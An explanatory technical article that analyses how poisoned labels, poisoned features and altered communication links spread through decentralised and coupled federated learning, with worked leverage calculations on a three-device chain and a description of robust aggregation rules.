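# Robustness of decentralised learning to poisoned labels, poisoned features and manipulated communication graphs

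## Training on a graph of devices and what an attacker can alter

Decentralised learning trains machine-learning models on many devices without gathering their data in one place. Each device, such as a phone, heart-rate monitor or weather station, keeps its own data, trains a model on them, and exchanges the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) with a few other devices, called its neighbours. The devices and the links between them form a graph. Decentralised learning has no central server, unlike the best-known form of federated learning, in which a server collects an update from every device, combines the updates and sends back the result.

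Decentralised training keeps raw data where they arose and spreads communication over the network, and on a well-connected graph training continues if any one machine fails. But it removes the one party that could inspect all the contributions together. Each device receives only parameters from its neighbours, not their data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of a social media platform that trains its content-moderation model in this way. Some users label harmful posts as safe, their devices train on the false labels, and the resulting parameters go out to devices whose own data are sound. The damage depends on the training rule, the graph and what the attacker has changed.

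### Local steps and averaging

A single device trains a model on examples, each made up of input numbers (the features) and an answer (the label). A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and its gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. The device adjusts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and adjusts them again.

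Decentralised gradient descent adds an exchange to this. Write wᵢ for the parameters of device i, fᵢ for the loss on its own data and η for the step size. Every iteration then has three parts:

1. Local update: device i computes vᵢ = wᵢ − η∇fᵢ(wᵢ).
2. Exchange: it sends vᵢ to its neighbours and receives their updated parameters.
3. Aggregation: it sets its new wᵢ to the weighted average Σⱼ Eᵢⱼvⱼ, taken over its neighbours and itself.

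The weights Eᵢⱼ form the mixing matrix, which has a zero entry wherever two devices have no link. Each row sums to one, so every device computes a weighted average, and each column sums to one, so every device's parameters carry the same total weight across the network. A matrix of non-negative weights with both properties is called doubly stochastic.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a common way to set mixing weights, gives each link the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the neighbour counts of the two devices it connects. Each device gives itself the remaining weight, so that its weights sum to 1. In a chain of three devices, 1–2–3, device 2 has two neighbours and the end devices have one each, so both links get weight 1/3 and the rows of the mixing matrix are (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3).

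The column sums have a consequence for attacks. Averaging with such a matrix leaves the mean of all the devices' parameters where it was, so the mean moves only through the local updates:

new mean = old mean − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(wᵢ)

with n the number of devices. A device with corrupted data therefore supplies one n-th of the sum behind every movement of the mean, whatever its place in the graph. This holds only for plain weighted averaging. Many proposed defences replace the third part of the iteration with a robust aggregator, a rule that discards, trims or clips the neighbours' models that look extreme, and then the equal shares are no longer guaranteed.

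Decentralised gradient descent is meant to give every device the same model. Peng and colleagues prove that, with a step size of 1/√K over K iterations, the squared distance between any honest device's model and the average of the honest devices' models shrinks in proportion to 1/K, even when some devices train on poisoned labels. The proof assumes smooth losses and a limit on how far any device's gradient can be from the honest devices' average gradient. In their experiments on a densely linked graph of ten devices, the remaining disagreement between models was of the order of 10⁻⁵.

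### Separate models joined by a penalty

A single model suits devices with similar data, but devices' data often differ. For example, a weather station on the coast and one far inland record different climates, and a model trained on both may fit neither well. Such differences between honest devices' data are usually called heterogeneity. To handle it, SarcheshmehPour, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Networked Federated Learning*, let each device keep its own parameters but discourage differences between the parameters of linked devices. They assume that the devices fall into a few clusters and that the best parameters are nearly the same within each cluster. The algorithm has to find these clusters from the data and the graph.

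Their method goes by the name of generalised total variation minimisation. The version that uses squared differences is the backbone of a textbook from Aalto University, Jung (2025), in *Federated Learning*, and chooses all the devices' parameters together so as to minimise

Σᵢ fᵢ(wᵢ) + α Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where the second sum runs over the links and Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between devices i and j. That second sum is the coupling, and α, the coupling strength, sets how heavily it counts against the local losses. (Other penalties on the difference are possible, and they change how hard a single bad neighbour can pull.) A link has two jobs in this scheme. It is a channel for messages, and it also encodes a claim that the data at its two ends are alike. A false link is thus a false claim of likeness, and training will act on it.

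The devices can minimise this sum without a coordinator that sees the data. Device i repeats the step

new wᵢ = wᵢ − η( ∇fᵢ(wᵢ) + 2α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(wᵢ − wⱼ) )

which needs its own data, its neighbours' current parameters and the weights of its own links. Collecting terms shows how close this is to averaging: the new parameters are a mixture of old ones, with weight 2ηαAᵢⱼ on neighbour j, less a gradient step. The difference lies in what happens as the steps get smaller. In the coupled scheme the mixing and the gradient step shrink together, so α fixes the balance between them and the devices can settle on different models. In decentralised gradient descent the mixing keeps its full strength while the gradient step shrinks, and agreement wins.

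How closely the coupled devices agree depends on α and on the graph. The graph Laplacian, L, is a matrix that represents the graph. Each diagonal entry is a device's weighted degree, the sum of the weights on its links. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the link between two devices, or zero if they are not linked. For the three-device chain with unit weights, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If each device has a single parameter and w is the vector of these parameters, the coupling equals α times wᵀLw.

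The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero, because the penalty is zero when all devices have the same parameters. The next one, λ₂, measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero exactly when the graph is split into separate pieces, and adding a link never lowers it. The chain has λ₂ = 1. Adding a link of unit weight between devices 1 and 3 would raise λ₂ to 3, and cutting either existing link would lower it to 0.

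With α = 0 the devices train alone. For large α a short argument shows that they converge on one model. Hand every device the same parameters c. The coupling then vanishes, so the sum to be minimised equals the total loss Σᵢ fᵢ(c), and the true minimum cannot be higher than that. At the minimum, on the other hand, the coupling is at least αλ₂ times the summed squared distances of the devices' parameters from their mean. As long as losses are never negative, it follows that

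Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − mean‖² ≤ Σᵢ fᵢ(c) / (αλ₂)

Jung proves the result for linear models with squared-error loss, where the numerator is the noise in the labels. On a connected graph, the devices' models approach a single model as α grows, and a smaller α is enough when λ₂ is large. On a disconnected graph, λ₂ is zero, so the bound gives no information, and each component trains independently. At intermediate values of α, the parameters are nearly constant over clusters, which widen as α rises. Strong coupling does not favour honest data, because it makes all the devices agree, including any that an attacker has poisoned.

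The three-device chain, with data added, is small enough to follow by hand. Each device holds one training example, with feature 1 and label yᵢ. Its model multiplies the feature by a single parameter wᵢ, so the prediction is wᵢ itself and the squared-error loss is (yᵢ − wᵢ)². The links 1–2 and 2–3 have weight 1. The three devices together minimise

(y₁ − w₁)² + (y₂ − w₂)² + (y₃ − w₃)² + α(w₁ − w₂)² + α(w₂ − w₃)²

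Device 3 receives no messages directly from device 1. If an attacker corrupts device 1's data, any effect reaches device 3 only through device 2, which is honest.

### Labels, features and links

In a textbook exercise, Jung asks students whether attacking the labels, attacking the features, or adding or removing links does the most harm to coupled linear models.

Label poisoning changes the labels of training examples but not their inputs, so an example (x, y) becomes (x, y + Δy). In classification, the common form is label flipping, which swaps one class for another. Peng and colleagues test it on images of handwritten digits by having the poisoned device relabel every digit b as 9 − b, so a 0 becomes a 9.

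Feature poisoning changes an input x to x + Δx. If the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, this is a clean-label attack, and comparing the labels with the original records does not reveal it.

Link manipulation alters the graph but not the data. The attacker adds, removes or reweights connections, and so controls which neighbours' parameters a device averages with its own, or how strongly its parameters are coupled to theirs.

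For linear models with squared-error loss, the trained parameters solve a system of linear equations. Labels appear only on the right-hand side, so doubling a label change exactly doubles the resulting shift in every device's parameters. Features appear on both sides, and link weights appear in the matrix on the left, together with α. Changing features or link weights therefore alters how the trained parameters depend on all the data, including unpoisoned labels, and the effect is generally not proportional to the size of the change.

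Altered data are a weaker weapon than altered messages. A poisoned device, in the sense used by Peng and colleagues, follows the protocol in every respect. It computes a real gradient, sends the parameters it really has and averages in what its neighbours send; only its data are false. A Byzantine device may send its neighbours any parameters whatever, different ones to each if it likes. Jung describes an attacker who controls a communication link and replaces the parameters passing along it, and for the device at the receiving end this amounts to the same thing as a Byzantine neighbour. (It is not link manipulation as defined above, since the graph stays as it was and only the contents of the messages change.)

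A Byzantine device is a much stronger attacker than a device with poisoned labels. It can send numbers of any size, and under plain averaging one message with a large enough error can ruin a neighbour's model. Flipped labels affect the model only through the gradient. In softmax regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the gradient on one example is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the features. A wrong label cannot make that difference large, and Peng and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the poisoned gradients stay within a bounded distance of the honest average. A device with poisoned labels also keeps taking in its neighbours' sound parameters, which pull its model back towards theirs, whereas a Byzantine device can ignore everything it receives.

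The bound depends on labels coming from a fixed list. In a regression problem such as the three-device chain, a label can be any number, so a limit exists only if something outside the model imposes one, such as a range check on incoming readings. Poisoned features can also be arbitrarily large, so unrestricted data poisoning is much closer to the Byzantine case than label flipping is.

Attackers also differ in their aims. Untargeted attacks, which Jung calls denial of service, are meant to make the model worse in general. In one of his exercises, students build a network of Finnish weather stations and poison more and more of them until the validation error at one chosen station, the error on data held back from training, has risen by 20 per cent. The attack targets one station but worsens its predictions in general, not just for particular inputs. A model with a backdoor behaves normally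 on ordinary data but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a certain trigger. Jung describes the trigger as a region of the feature space that need not contain any of the victim's own data. The two aims call for different tests, because a drop in average accuracy reveals denial of service but a successful backdoor can leave average accuracy unchanged. A defence that preserves accuracy may therefore have done nothing against a backdoor.

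### One link per step

Errors caused by poisoned data on one device spread through the network as fast as the devices exchange messages. Jung traces this along a chain of three devices, where an attacker alters device 1's data just before iteration k. Device 1's update is then wrong at iteration k. Device 2 uses the wrong parameters in its own update at iteration k + 1, and the error reaches device 3 at iteration k + 2.

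We can quantify this in the worked example by running the coupled scheme twice from the same starting point, with α = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The only difference is that the attacker has raised device 1's label by one unit in the second run. The table shows how much each device's parameter differs between the runs. These differences come from applying the update rule by hand, not from a published experiment, and they do not depend on the true labels.

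| After step | Device 1 (poisoned) | Device 2 (honest) | Device 3 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.008 |

When the error first arrives, each link passes on a fraction 2ηα of it, here one fifth, so the entries along the diagonal fall from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.008. The false label stays in device 1's data and affects every later gradient, so the differences keep growing until training converges, and the small early values are not evidence of protection. The final differences depend on α and the graph, and no longer on the step size.

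Decentralised gradient descent spreads the error one step sooner, because each device exchanges parameters after its local update in the same iteration. With the mixing matrix given earlier, device 2 takes on a third of device 1's error in the first iteration, and some of it reaches device 3 in the second. In either scheme, the number of steps needed to reach every device grows with the graph's diameter, the largest number of links separating any two devices. Training normally runs for far more iterations than that, so on a connected graph distance may weaken the poison but does not keep it out under plain averaging or squared coupling.

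### Leverage and contamination rates

Attacks can be compared by their leverage, which is the change in the trained parameters of an honest device (one the attacker does not control) per unit of manipulation. For example, if raising a label by 2 units moves an honest device's parameter by 0.5 once training has settled, the label's leverage over that device is 0.25.

Leverage has to be considered together with the devices' error on clean data, because a network that always returned zero for every parameter would, as Jung remarks, be completely insensitive to tampering but useless. Leverage is also measured in different units for different attacks (per unit of label, feature or link weight), so a larger figure for one kind of attack does not necessarily mean that kind is more dangerous.

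Peng and colleagues describe the number and placement of poisoned devices with two rates. The global contamination rate is the share of all devices that are poisoned. The local contamination rate is the largest share of poisoned devices in any honest device's neighbourhood, which includes the device itself.

The global and local rates can be close together or far apart. In their experiments one device in ten is poisoned, so the global rate is 1/10. On the densely linked two-castle graph, the worst-placed honest device has nine devices in its neighbourhood, including itself, and the local rate is 1/9. On the fan graph, nine honest devices form a line and the poisoned device is linked to all of them. The neighbourhood of an honest device at the end of the line contains only itself, one honest neighbour and the poisoned device, so the local rate is 1/3 although the global rate is still 1/10.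 The local rate can also be lower than the global rate. Suppose seven honest devices are all linked to one another, and three poisoned devices form a chain with one end linked to one of the seven. The global rate is 3/10, but the honest device linked to the chain has eight devices in its neighbourhood, only one of them poisoned, so the local rate is 1/8. If every device is linked to every other, the two rates are equal.

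In the three-device chain, one poisoned device gives a global rate of 1/3, whichever device it is. If device 1 is poisoned, the local rate is also 1/3. This rate comes from device 2, whose neighbourhood is the whole network; device 3 has no poisoned neighbour. If device 2 is poisoned, the local rate rises to 1/2, because each end device's neighbourhood contains only itself and device 2. An attacker who controls device 1 can also raise the local rate to 1/2 by cutting the link between devices 2 and 3, which leaves only devices 1 and 2 in device 2's neighbourhood. However, the attacker can then no longer influence device 3.

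## How coupling between devices spreads one corrupted label

If the three-device chain trains with α = 1 until its parameters stop changing, a one-unit error in device 1's label shifts the parameters of devices 1, 2 and 3 by 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. These final values solve a small system of linear equations, which shows how they depend on α and the graph.

### The leverage matrix

At the minimum of the training objective, its derivative with respect to each parameter is zero. For the three-device chain this gives

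w₁ − y₁ + α(w₁ − w₂) = 0

w₂ − y₂ + α(w₂ − w₁) + α(w₂ − w₃) = 0

w₃ − y₃ + α(w₃ − w₂) = 0

In matrix form the equations are (I + αL)w = y, where L is the graph Laplacian, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. The eigenvalues of L are never negative, so those of I + αL are at least 1 and the matrix has an inverse. The trained parameters are therefore

w = (I + αL)⁻¹ y

The entry in row i and column j of this inverse is the leverage of device j's label over device i, which is the change in device i's parameter when device j's label rises by one unit. The matrix contains no labels, so leverage does not depend on the true labels.

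Working out the first column gives the leverage of device 1's label over each device:

- device 1: (1 + 3α + α²) / ((1 + α)(1 + 3α))
- device 2: α / (1 + 3α)
- device 3: α² / ((1 + α)(1 + 3α))

| α | Device 1 (poisoned) | Device 2 (honest) | Device 3 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.384 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
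| no limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

These figures and the others for the chain below are direct calculations, not published measurements. *Spanning Forests and the Golden Ratio* (Chebotarev, 2007) proves a formula for chains of any length in which every entry is a ratio built from Fibonacci numbers. The row for α = 1 (5/8, 2/8 and 1/8) agrees with that formula.

If device 1 had m examples with the same feature instead of one, a single false label would shift their average label by only 1/m of that label's error, and every leverage in the table would be divided by m.

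### A fixed total

Adding the three equations together gives a simple result. Each link contributes two terms of equal size and opposite sign, such as α(w₁ − w₂) in device 1's equation and α(w₂ − w₁) in device 2's. All the coupling terms cancel, which leaves

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃

for every value of α. The same cancellation happens on any undirected graph. If an attacker raises one label by one unit, the trained parameters rise by one unit in total, so every column of the leverage matrix sums to one.

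A fixed total would mean little if some shifts were negative, because large errors in opposite directions could then cancel in the sum. To rule this out, rearrange device i's equation as

wᵢ = (yᵢ + α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ wⱼ) / (1 + αdᵢ)

where dᵢ is the weighted degree of device i. Each parameter is a weighted average of the device's own label and its neighbours' parameters, and the shifts caused by the attack obey the same rule. Suppose some shifts were negative, and take the device with the most negative one. Its own label has not fallen, and none of its neighbours has a more negative shift. A weighted average of these values must lie above the most negative shift, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applied to the largest shift shows that it occurs at the poisoned device.

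Leverages are therefore shares of a fixed amount of damage, which squared coupling redistributes but does not reduce. At α = 1, the poisoned device keeps 62.5 per cent of its label error, and the rest goes to devices 2 and 3. Because the poisoned device always has the largest share, a single corrupted label can never shift an honest device by half the label error or more.

Mathematicians knew this matrix long before anyone applied it to poisoned data. Andrade and Dahl (2025), in *Doubly Stochastic Matrices and Modified Laplacian Matrices of Graphs*, study it for unweighted graphs and α = 1. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *On Proximity Measures for Graph Vertices*, allow any positive link weights, which covers every other α, because multiplying all the weights by α has the same effect as changing the coupling strength. Chebotarev and Shamis use the entries to measure how close two points in a network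 are, counting all the connections between them, not only the shortest. An attacker who corrupts one device has more influence over devices that are closer to it in this sense.

All devices are treated equally only if they have the same feature value. If the features differ, the conserved quantity is a weighted sum, and an attacker who changes features can change the weights.

### Why position stops mattering

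The limit of 1/3 for every device in the chain is a case of a general rule, which follows from a theorem about rooted forests. A rooted forest is a set of links with no closed loop, in which one device in each connected group is marked as the root (a device with none of these links is a group of its own). Its weight is the product of the weights of its links, which is α^k for a forest of k unit links. The theorem, which Chebotarev and Shamis use, gives the leverage of device j's label over device i as the total weight of the forests in which i belongs to a group rooted at j, divided by the total weight of all forests.

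The chain has one forest with no links, four with one link (two links to choose from, each with two possible roots) and three with both links, so the total weight is 1 + 4α + 3α². Device 3 belongs to a group rooted at device 1 only if the forest has both links and its root is device 1, and that forest has weight α². Dividing α² by the total weight gives the formula for device 3 above.

As α grows, the forests with the most links outweigh all the others. On a connected graph of n devices, these forests join all the devices into one group. Each such set of links appears n times, once with each device as the root, so device j is the root in one of the n cases. Every leverage therefore approaches 1/n, regardless of the graph's shape or the poisoned device's position.

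How large α has to be for this depends on λ₂. As Andrade and Dahl note for α = 1, the eigenvalues of the leverage matrix are 1/(1 + λ) for each eigenvalue λ of the Laplacian; for general α they are 1/(1 + αλ). The eigenvalue zero supplies the equal share 1/n, and the others supply everything that depends on position. It follows that no leverage differs from 1/n by more than

(1 − 1/n) / (1 + αλ₂)

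In the chain, with λ₂ = 1 and α = 10, this limit is 0.061, and the largest actual difference is 0.051. The position of the poisoned device also matters less as α grows. At α = 1, an error at device 1 passes 37.5 per cent of its size to the honest devices, compared with 50 per cent for an error at device 2, in the middle. At α = 10 the figures are 62 and 65 per cent, and both approach two thirds as α increases further.

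A better-connected graph has much the same effect as stronger coupling. If devices 1 and 3 were also linked, λ₂ would be 3 instead of 1, and the leverages at α = 1 would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Device 3's leverage would double, and the poisoned device's would fall.

### Leverage that rises and then falls

In sparse graphs, moderate coupling keeps most of the damage close to its source. Andrade and Dahl prove that along a chain with coupling strength α = 1, the leverage at least halves with every link. In a chain of four devices, for example, an error at one end has leverages of 13/21, 5/21, 2/21 and 1/21. They extend the result to trees (graphs without closed loops), where it holds along any path from the poisoned device to an outermost device. For other coupling strengths, the same argument shows that at most α/(1 + α) of the leverage remains after each link, which is up to 10/11 at α = 10.

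Adding devices to the far end of such a chain does little to dilute the error. Chebotarev shows that, at α = 1, as the chain gets longer, the share kept by a device at the end tends to about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. A chain of 100 devices has λ₂ of about 0.001, so α would have to be well above 1,000 for the devices to share the error evenly.

In the three-device chain, both honest devices' leverages rise steadily with α. In longer chains they can rise and then fall. Suppose that the poisoned device is far from both ends of a very long chain with unit links, and write s for √(1 + 4α). The leverage over a device k links away is then

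(1/s) · ((s − 1)/(s + 1))ᵏ

For the next neighbour (k = 1), this is 0.07 at α = 0.1 and peaks at about 0.17 near α = 1.2. It then falls to 0.11 at α = 10 and 0.05 at α = 100, approaching 1/n as α grows.

A random walk shows why there is a peak. A token starts at an honest device i. At each device it visits, the token either stops, with probability 1/(1 + αd) for a device of weighted degree d, or moves to a neighbour chosen in proportion to link weight. The weighted-average formula for wᵢ implies that the leverage of device j's label over device i is the probability that the token stops at j. (Chebotarev gives a closely related interpretation, in which the walk has a random number of steps.) With weak coupling, a token that starts next to the poisoned device usually stops before reaching it. With very strong coupling, the token moves far along the chain and is about as likely to stop at one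 device as at any other. Its chance of stopping at the poisoned device is highest at an intermediate coupling strength.

For devices farther from the poisoned one, leverage peaks at a lower value and at a higher α. It peaks at 0.09 near α = 4.2 for a device two links away, and at 0.04 near α = 25 for a device five links away. Raising α from 2 to 4 in such a chain therefore protects the immediate neighbours but exposes devices farther off to more damage. Stronger coupling increases the damage that leaves the poisoned device, but does not necessarily increase the damage to every honest device.

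### What Jung's bounds assume

Jung's textbook contains two upper bounds on the harm that wrong labels do to coupled linear models. Both are lower when coupling is strong and the graph is well connected. This seems to conflict with the table for the three-device chain because of what the bounds measure.

His sensitivity bound (Proposition 8.1) compares the parameters trained on the original labels with those trained on altered ones. It assumes that only the labels change, that the models are linear with squared-error loss and squared coupling, and that the graph is connected, so that λ₂ is above zero. Each device also has a matrix, the average over its examples of the feature vector times its own transpose, which records how well the device's data determine each combination of parameters. Let λmax be the largest eigenvalue of any device's matrix, and λ̄min the smallest eigenvalue of the average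 of these matrices over all devices. The bound requires λ̄min to be above zero, which means that the pooled data determine a unique model, though a single device's data need not.

Under these conditions, the sum of the squared shifts in all the devices' parameters is at most

λmax(1 + ρ²)² / (min{αλ₂ρ², λ̄min/2})² × (sum of squared label changes)

where ρ = λ̄min/(4λmax). In the three-device chain λmax and λ̄min are both 1 and ρ is 1/4. For a one-unit label change, the bound is 289 at α = 1, falls to about 4.5 at α = 8 and stays there for all larger α. The true sum is 0.47 at α = 1 and never exceeds 1 for any α. The bound is correct but so loose here that its slope is a poor guide to choosing α.

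It becomes infinite as α approaches zero because a device may have too few data to determine its own parameters. Without coupling to its neighbours, such a device's training problem has no unique solution, so coupling stabilises its training. In the chain, each device's single example is enough to determine its single parameter, so coupling does not provide this benefit.

Low sensitivity does not make a model accurate, so Jung also bounds the distance from the truth. This needs a further premise, that the same true parameter vector w* underlies the data of every device. Each label is then the correct linear prediction plus an error, which may be noise, a fault or an attack. Let S be the sum over devices of the mean squared label error, and w̄ the average of the trained parameters. By the bound on disagreement derived earlier, the devices' summed squared distances from w̄ are at most S/(αλ₂).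 Jung adds a limit on the error of w̄ itself:

‖w̄ − w*‖² ≤ 2(λmax + λmax²/(αλ₂)) · S / (nλ̄min²)

Both limits fall as α or λ₂ rises, and Jung concludes that designers should choose a graph with large λ₂. A large λ₂ also tends to speed up training.

We can test this advice on the chain. Suppose all the labels are correct except device 1's, which is one unit too high. The next table gives the squared errors after training.

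| α | All three devices | Device 1 (poisoned) | Devices 2 and 3 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.226 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.338 | 0.148 | 0.190 |
| no limit | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

The total squared error falls by two thirds, as the bounds suggest, but only the poisoned device improves, because its honest neighbours partly correct its model. The honest devices' combined squared error rises from 0 to 0.22. The sum of the unsquared errors is always 1. Squaring penalises a large error at one device more than the same error divided among three, so spreading the error evenly minimises the sum of squares.

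In this example, the average is off by 1/3 at every α, so its squared error stays at 0.11, while Jung's upper bound on that squared error falls from 1.33 at α = 1 to 0.67 as α grows. Linking devices 1 and 3 at α = 1, which raises λ₂, lowers the total squared error from 0.469 to 0.375 but raises the honest devices' part from 0.078 to 0.125. Raising α also lowers the total and raises the honest devices' part.

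The total is the right measure if the owner of device 1 is also a victim, such as a hospital whose records an intruder has altered, because correcting its model is then a benefit. If the attacker owns device 1, the accuracy of its model does not matter to anyone else, and only the last column is relevant.

### Other ways to measure the harm

Leaving the poisoned device out of the sum does not always solve the problem. *Analysis of Total Variation Minimization for Clustered Federated Learning* (Jung, 2024) bounds the disagreement within a chosen cluster of devices, which could be the honest ones. The bound contains a term for the links that cross the cluster's boundary. This term does not shrink as α grows, and it rises with the size of the parameters outside the cluster, which an attacker may control. The bound limits only disagreement, and the paper states that it gives no information about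 the error of the cluster's average. In the chain, as α rises, devices 2 and 3 approach perfect agreement on a value that is wrong by a third of the label error.

Research on opinion dynamics raises the same question of measurement. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) studies a model in which each person has a fixed internal opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions their neighbours express. The expressed opinions settle at values that solve the same equations as the coupled chain, with internal opinions in place of labels. The attacker can alter everyone's internal opinion, within an overall budget, and aims to maximise disagreement between neighbours.

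If the alterations follow an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue λ, the squared disagreement across links is proportional to λ/(1 + αλ)², which is largest when λ is close to 1/α. On the three-device chain, the attack that causes the most disagreement therefore pushes the middle device one way and the two ends the other when α is below 0.58. Above that value, it pushes the two ends in opposite directions. Gaitonde and colleagues show that, as the weight on neighbours' opinions rises, the best attack uses each eigenvector in turn. Under a different measure, which adds the spread of opinions around their average to the disagreement across links, the attacker's power depends only on λ₂.

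None of these measures detects an attack that raises every label by the same amount. Such an attack creates no disagreement between devices, and because the rows of the leverage matrix also sum to one, it shifts every device's parameter by that amount for any α and any graph. A large λ₂ limits how far an attacker can drive devices apart but doesn't prevent the attacker from shifting them all in the same direction.

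Jung's textbook itself contains a result that points the other way from his two bounds. It concerns a single update, in which a device minimises its own loss plus the coupling while its neighbours' parameters stay fixed. If the average of the parameters it receives is wrong by one unit, its new parameters shift by at most

1 / (1 + κ/(2αd))

where d is its weighted degree and κ is a lower bound on the curvature of its loss. To keep this small, Jung recommends a small α, small degrees and strongly curved local losses. In the chain κ is 2 and the limit is exact: device 3 takes on a fraction α/(1 + α) of any shift in device 2, which is half of it at α = 1.

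The two sets of recommendations conflict because one protects the whole network from label errors and the other protects a single device from its neighbours. A compromise through graph design is hard to find because λ₂ can be at most n/(n − 1) times the smallest weighted degree, so a graph with a large λ₂ cannot also have small degrees. The single-update result is more relevant to protecting an honest device from a poisoned neighbour.

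### What strong coupling gives honest devices

So far the honest labels have contained no errors, so an honest device has gained nothing from its neighbours. Real labels are noisy, and coupling averages the noise. Suppose all three devices have the same true parameter and each label has independent noise with variance σ². The variance of device 3's trained parameter is then σ² times the sum of the squared entries in its row of the leverage matrix. At α = 1 that row is (0.125, 0.25, 0.625), so the variance is 0.47σ², less than half the σ² that device 3 would have on its own. As α grows, the variance falls towards σ²/3.

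Now let the attacker add Δ to device 1's label on top of the noise. Device 3's expected squared error is the variance plus the square of Δ times its leverage. It can then be compared with σ², the error of training alone:

- At α = 1 the expected error is 0.47σ² + Δ²/64, so coupling helps device 3 as long as Δ is below about 5.8σ.
- With a single shared model the expected error is σ²/3 + Δ²/9, and sharing helps only if Δ is below about 2.4σ.

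The best coupling strength α for device 3 falls as the attack grows. With no attack, stronger coupling is always better. The best α is about 4 for Δ = σ and about 0.43 for Δ = 5σ, where it gives an expected error of 0.69σ². A single shared model would have an expected error of 3.1σ² at Δ = 5σ, about three times the error without cooperation. The best α is never zero, however, because under very weak coupling the reduction in noise is proportional to α while the squared damage at device 3 is proportional to α⁴. In practice, the defender has to choose α without knowing Δ.

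Squared coupling spreads the effect of a correct but unusual label in the same way as that of a poisoned one. If device 1 is a weather station in a warmer climate and its correct label is one unit higher than the others, device 3's parameter shifts by 0.125 at α = 1, just as it would if an attacker had raised the label by that amount.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Topology Compatibility Enables Personalization in Decentralized Learning*, analyse these costs and benefits without an attacker, and with noise in the gradients instead of the labels. They divide each device's excess loss into a part caused by coupling, which pulls the device away from its own best parameters, and a part caused by random fluctuation. They prove that coupled training can beat both separate training and the best single shared model, under conditions that include similar data on devices in matching positions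 in the graph. Both advantages survive small changes to the devices' best parameters, noise levels and links, and both persisted in all 120 altered configurations in synthetic tests on 14 devices. This guarantee covers a small label error, which in the three-device chain moves device 1's best parameter by exactly the size of the error, but it does not cover a large one.

If the attacker controls only one device, sharing is more likely to beat training alone in a larger network. With n devices and a single shared model, noise contributes σ²/n and the false label contributes Δ²/n², so sharing is better as long as Δ is below σ√(n(n − 1)), or about 9.5σ for ten devices and 99σ for a hundred. This advantage disappears if the number of poisoned devices grows with the network. When a tenth of all devices have labels that are 10σ too high, the shared model is off by σ on average however many devices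 there are, and each honest device would do better alone.

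## Flipped labels under plain averaging and under robust aggregation

In classification, a false label must come from a fixed list, which limits the harm it can do. So under label flipping, plain averaging sometimes does better than the robust aggregators meant to replace it.

### How far a wrong label can push a classifier

Softmax regression keeps a parameter vector xₖ for each of K classes. Given an input with features a, it turns the scores xₖ·a into probabilities pₖ, which are proportional to exp(xₖ·a). The loss on an example with label b is

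log Σₖ exp(xₖ·a) − x_b·a

The label appears only in the last term, which is linear in the parameters, so the curvature of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives) does not depend on the label. The gradient with respect to xₖ is pₖa for every class except the labelled one, where it is (pₖ − 1)a. Changing the label from b to c adds a to the gradient for class b and subtracts a from the gradient for class c. The total change has length √2‖a‖ at any stage of training, but in the chain a label error of Δ shifts the gradient by 2Δ, and Δ has no limit.

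How much this helps the defender depends on two distances. Let D, the disturbance, be the largest distance between a poisoned device's gradient and the average gradient of the honest devices. Let H, the heterogeneity, be the largest distance between an honest device's gradient and that average. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves upper bounds on both for softmax regression. The paper studies learning with a server, but the bounds concern only the devices' own losses, so they also hold on a graph. If all features are non-negative, as pixel values are, D and H are each at most 2√K times the length of the longest average feature vector on any device.

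When each honest device holds a single class that no other honest device holds, H also has a lower limit. With R honest devices and K classes, it is at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) times the length of the longest average feature vector among those devices. If the poisoned device's inputs are of similar size, D and H are therefore of the same order. But D could still be about eight times H with nine honest devices and ten classes, because the lower limit on H is then 0.8 feature lengths and the upper limit on D is 6.3. When the researchers measured D and H on handwritten digits, with one class per device, the two were close. They have no such proof for neural networks, but D stayed bounded throughout training in the networks they measured.

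When honest devices have similar data, H is small but D is not, so a poisoned device stands out. This favours rules that detect outliers.

### How robust aggregators work

Robust aggregators differ in how they treat extreme values. Suppose a device's model has one parameter, with value 1.0, and its neighbours send 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0. The 5.0 comes from a poisoned device. The equal-weight average of all five values is 1.84. The main alternatives work as follows.

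- **Trimmed mean** treats each parameter separately. It sorts the received values, drops as many from each end as there are poisoned neighbours, and averages the rest. Here it drops 0.9 and 5.0 and returns 1.10.
- **Iterative outlier scissor (IOS)** computes the weighted average of all the models, using the mixing weights, and discards the model farthest from it. It repeats this once for each poisoned neighbour and returns the weighted average of the remaining models. Here it discards 5.0 and returns 1.05. An older rule called FABA does the same with equal weights.
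- **Centred clipping** starts from a reference point, normally the device's own model. It takes the difference between each received model and this point, shortens any difference longer than a threshold, and adds the average of the differences to the reference point. With a threshold of 0.5, the difference of 4.0 shrinks to 0.5 and the result is 1.14.
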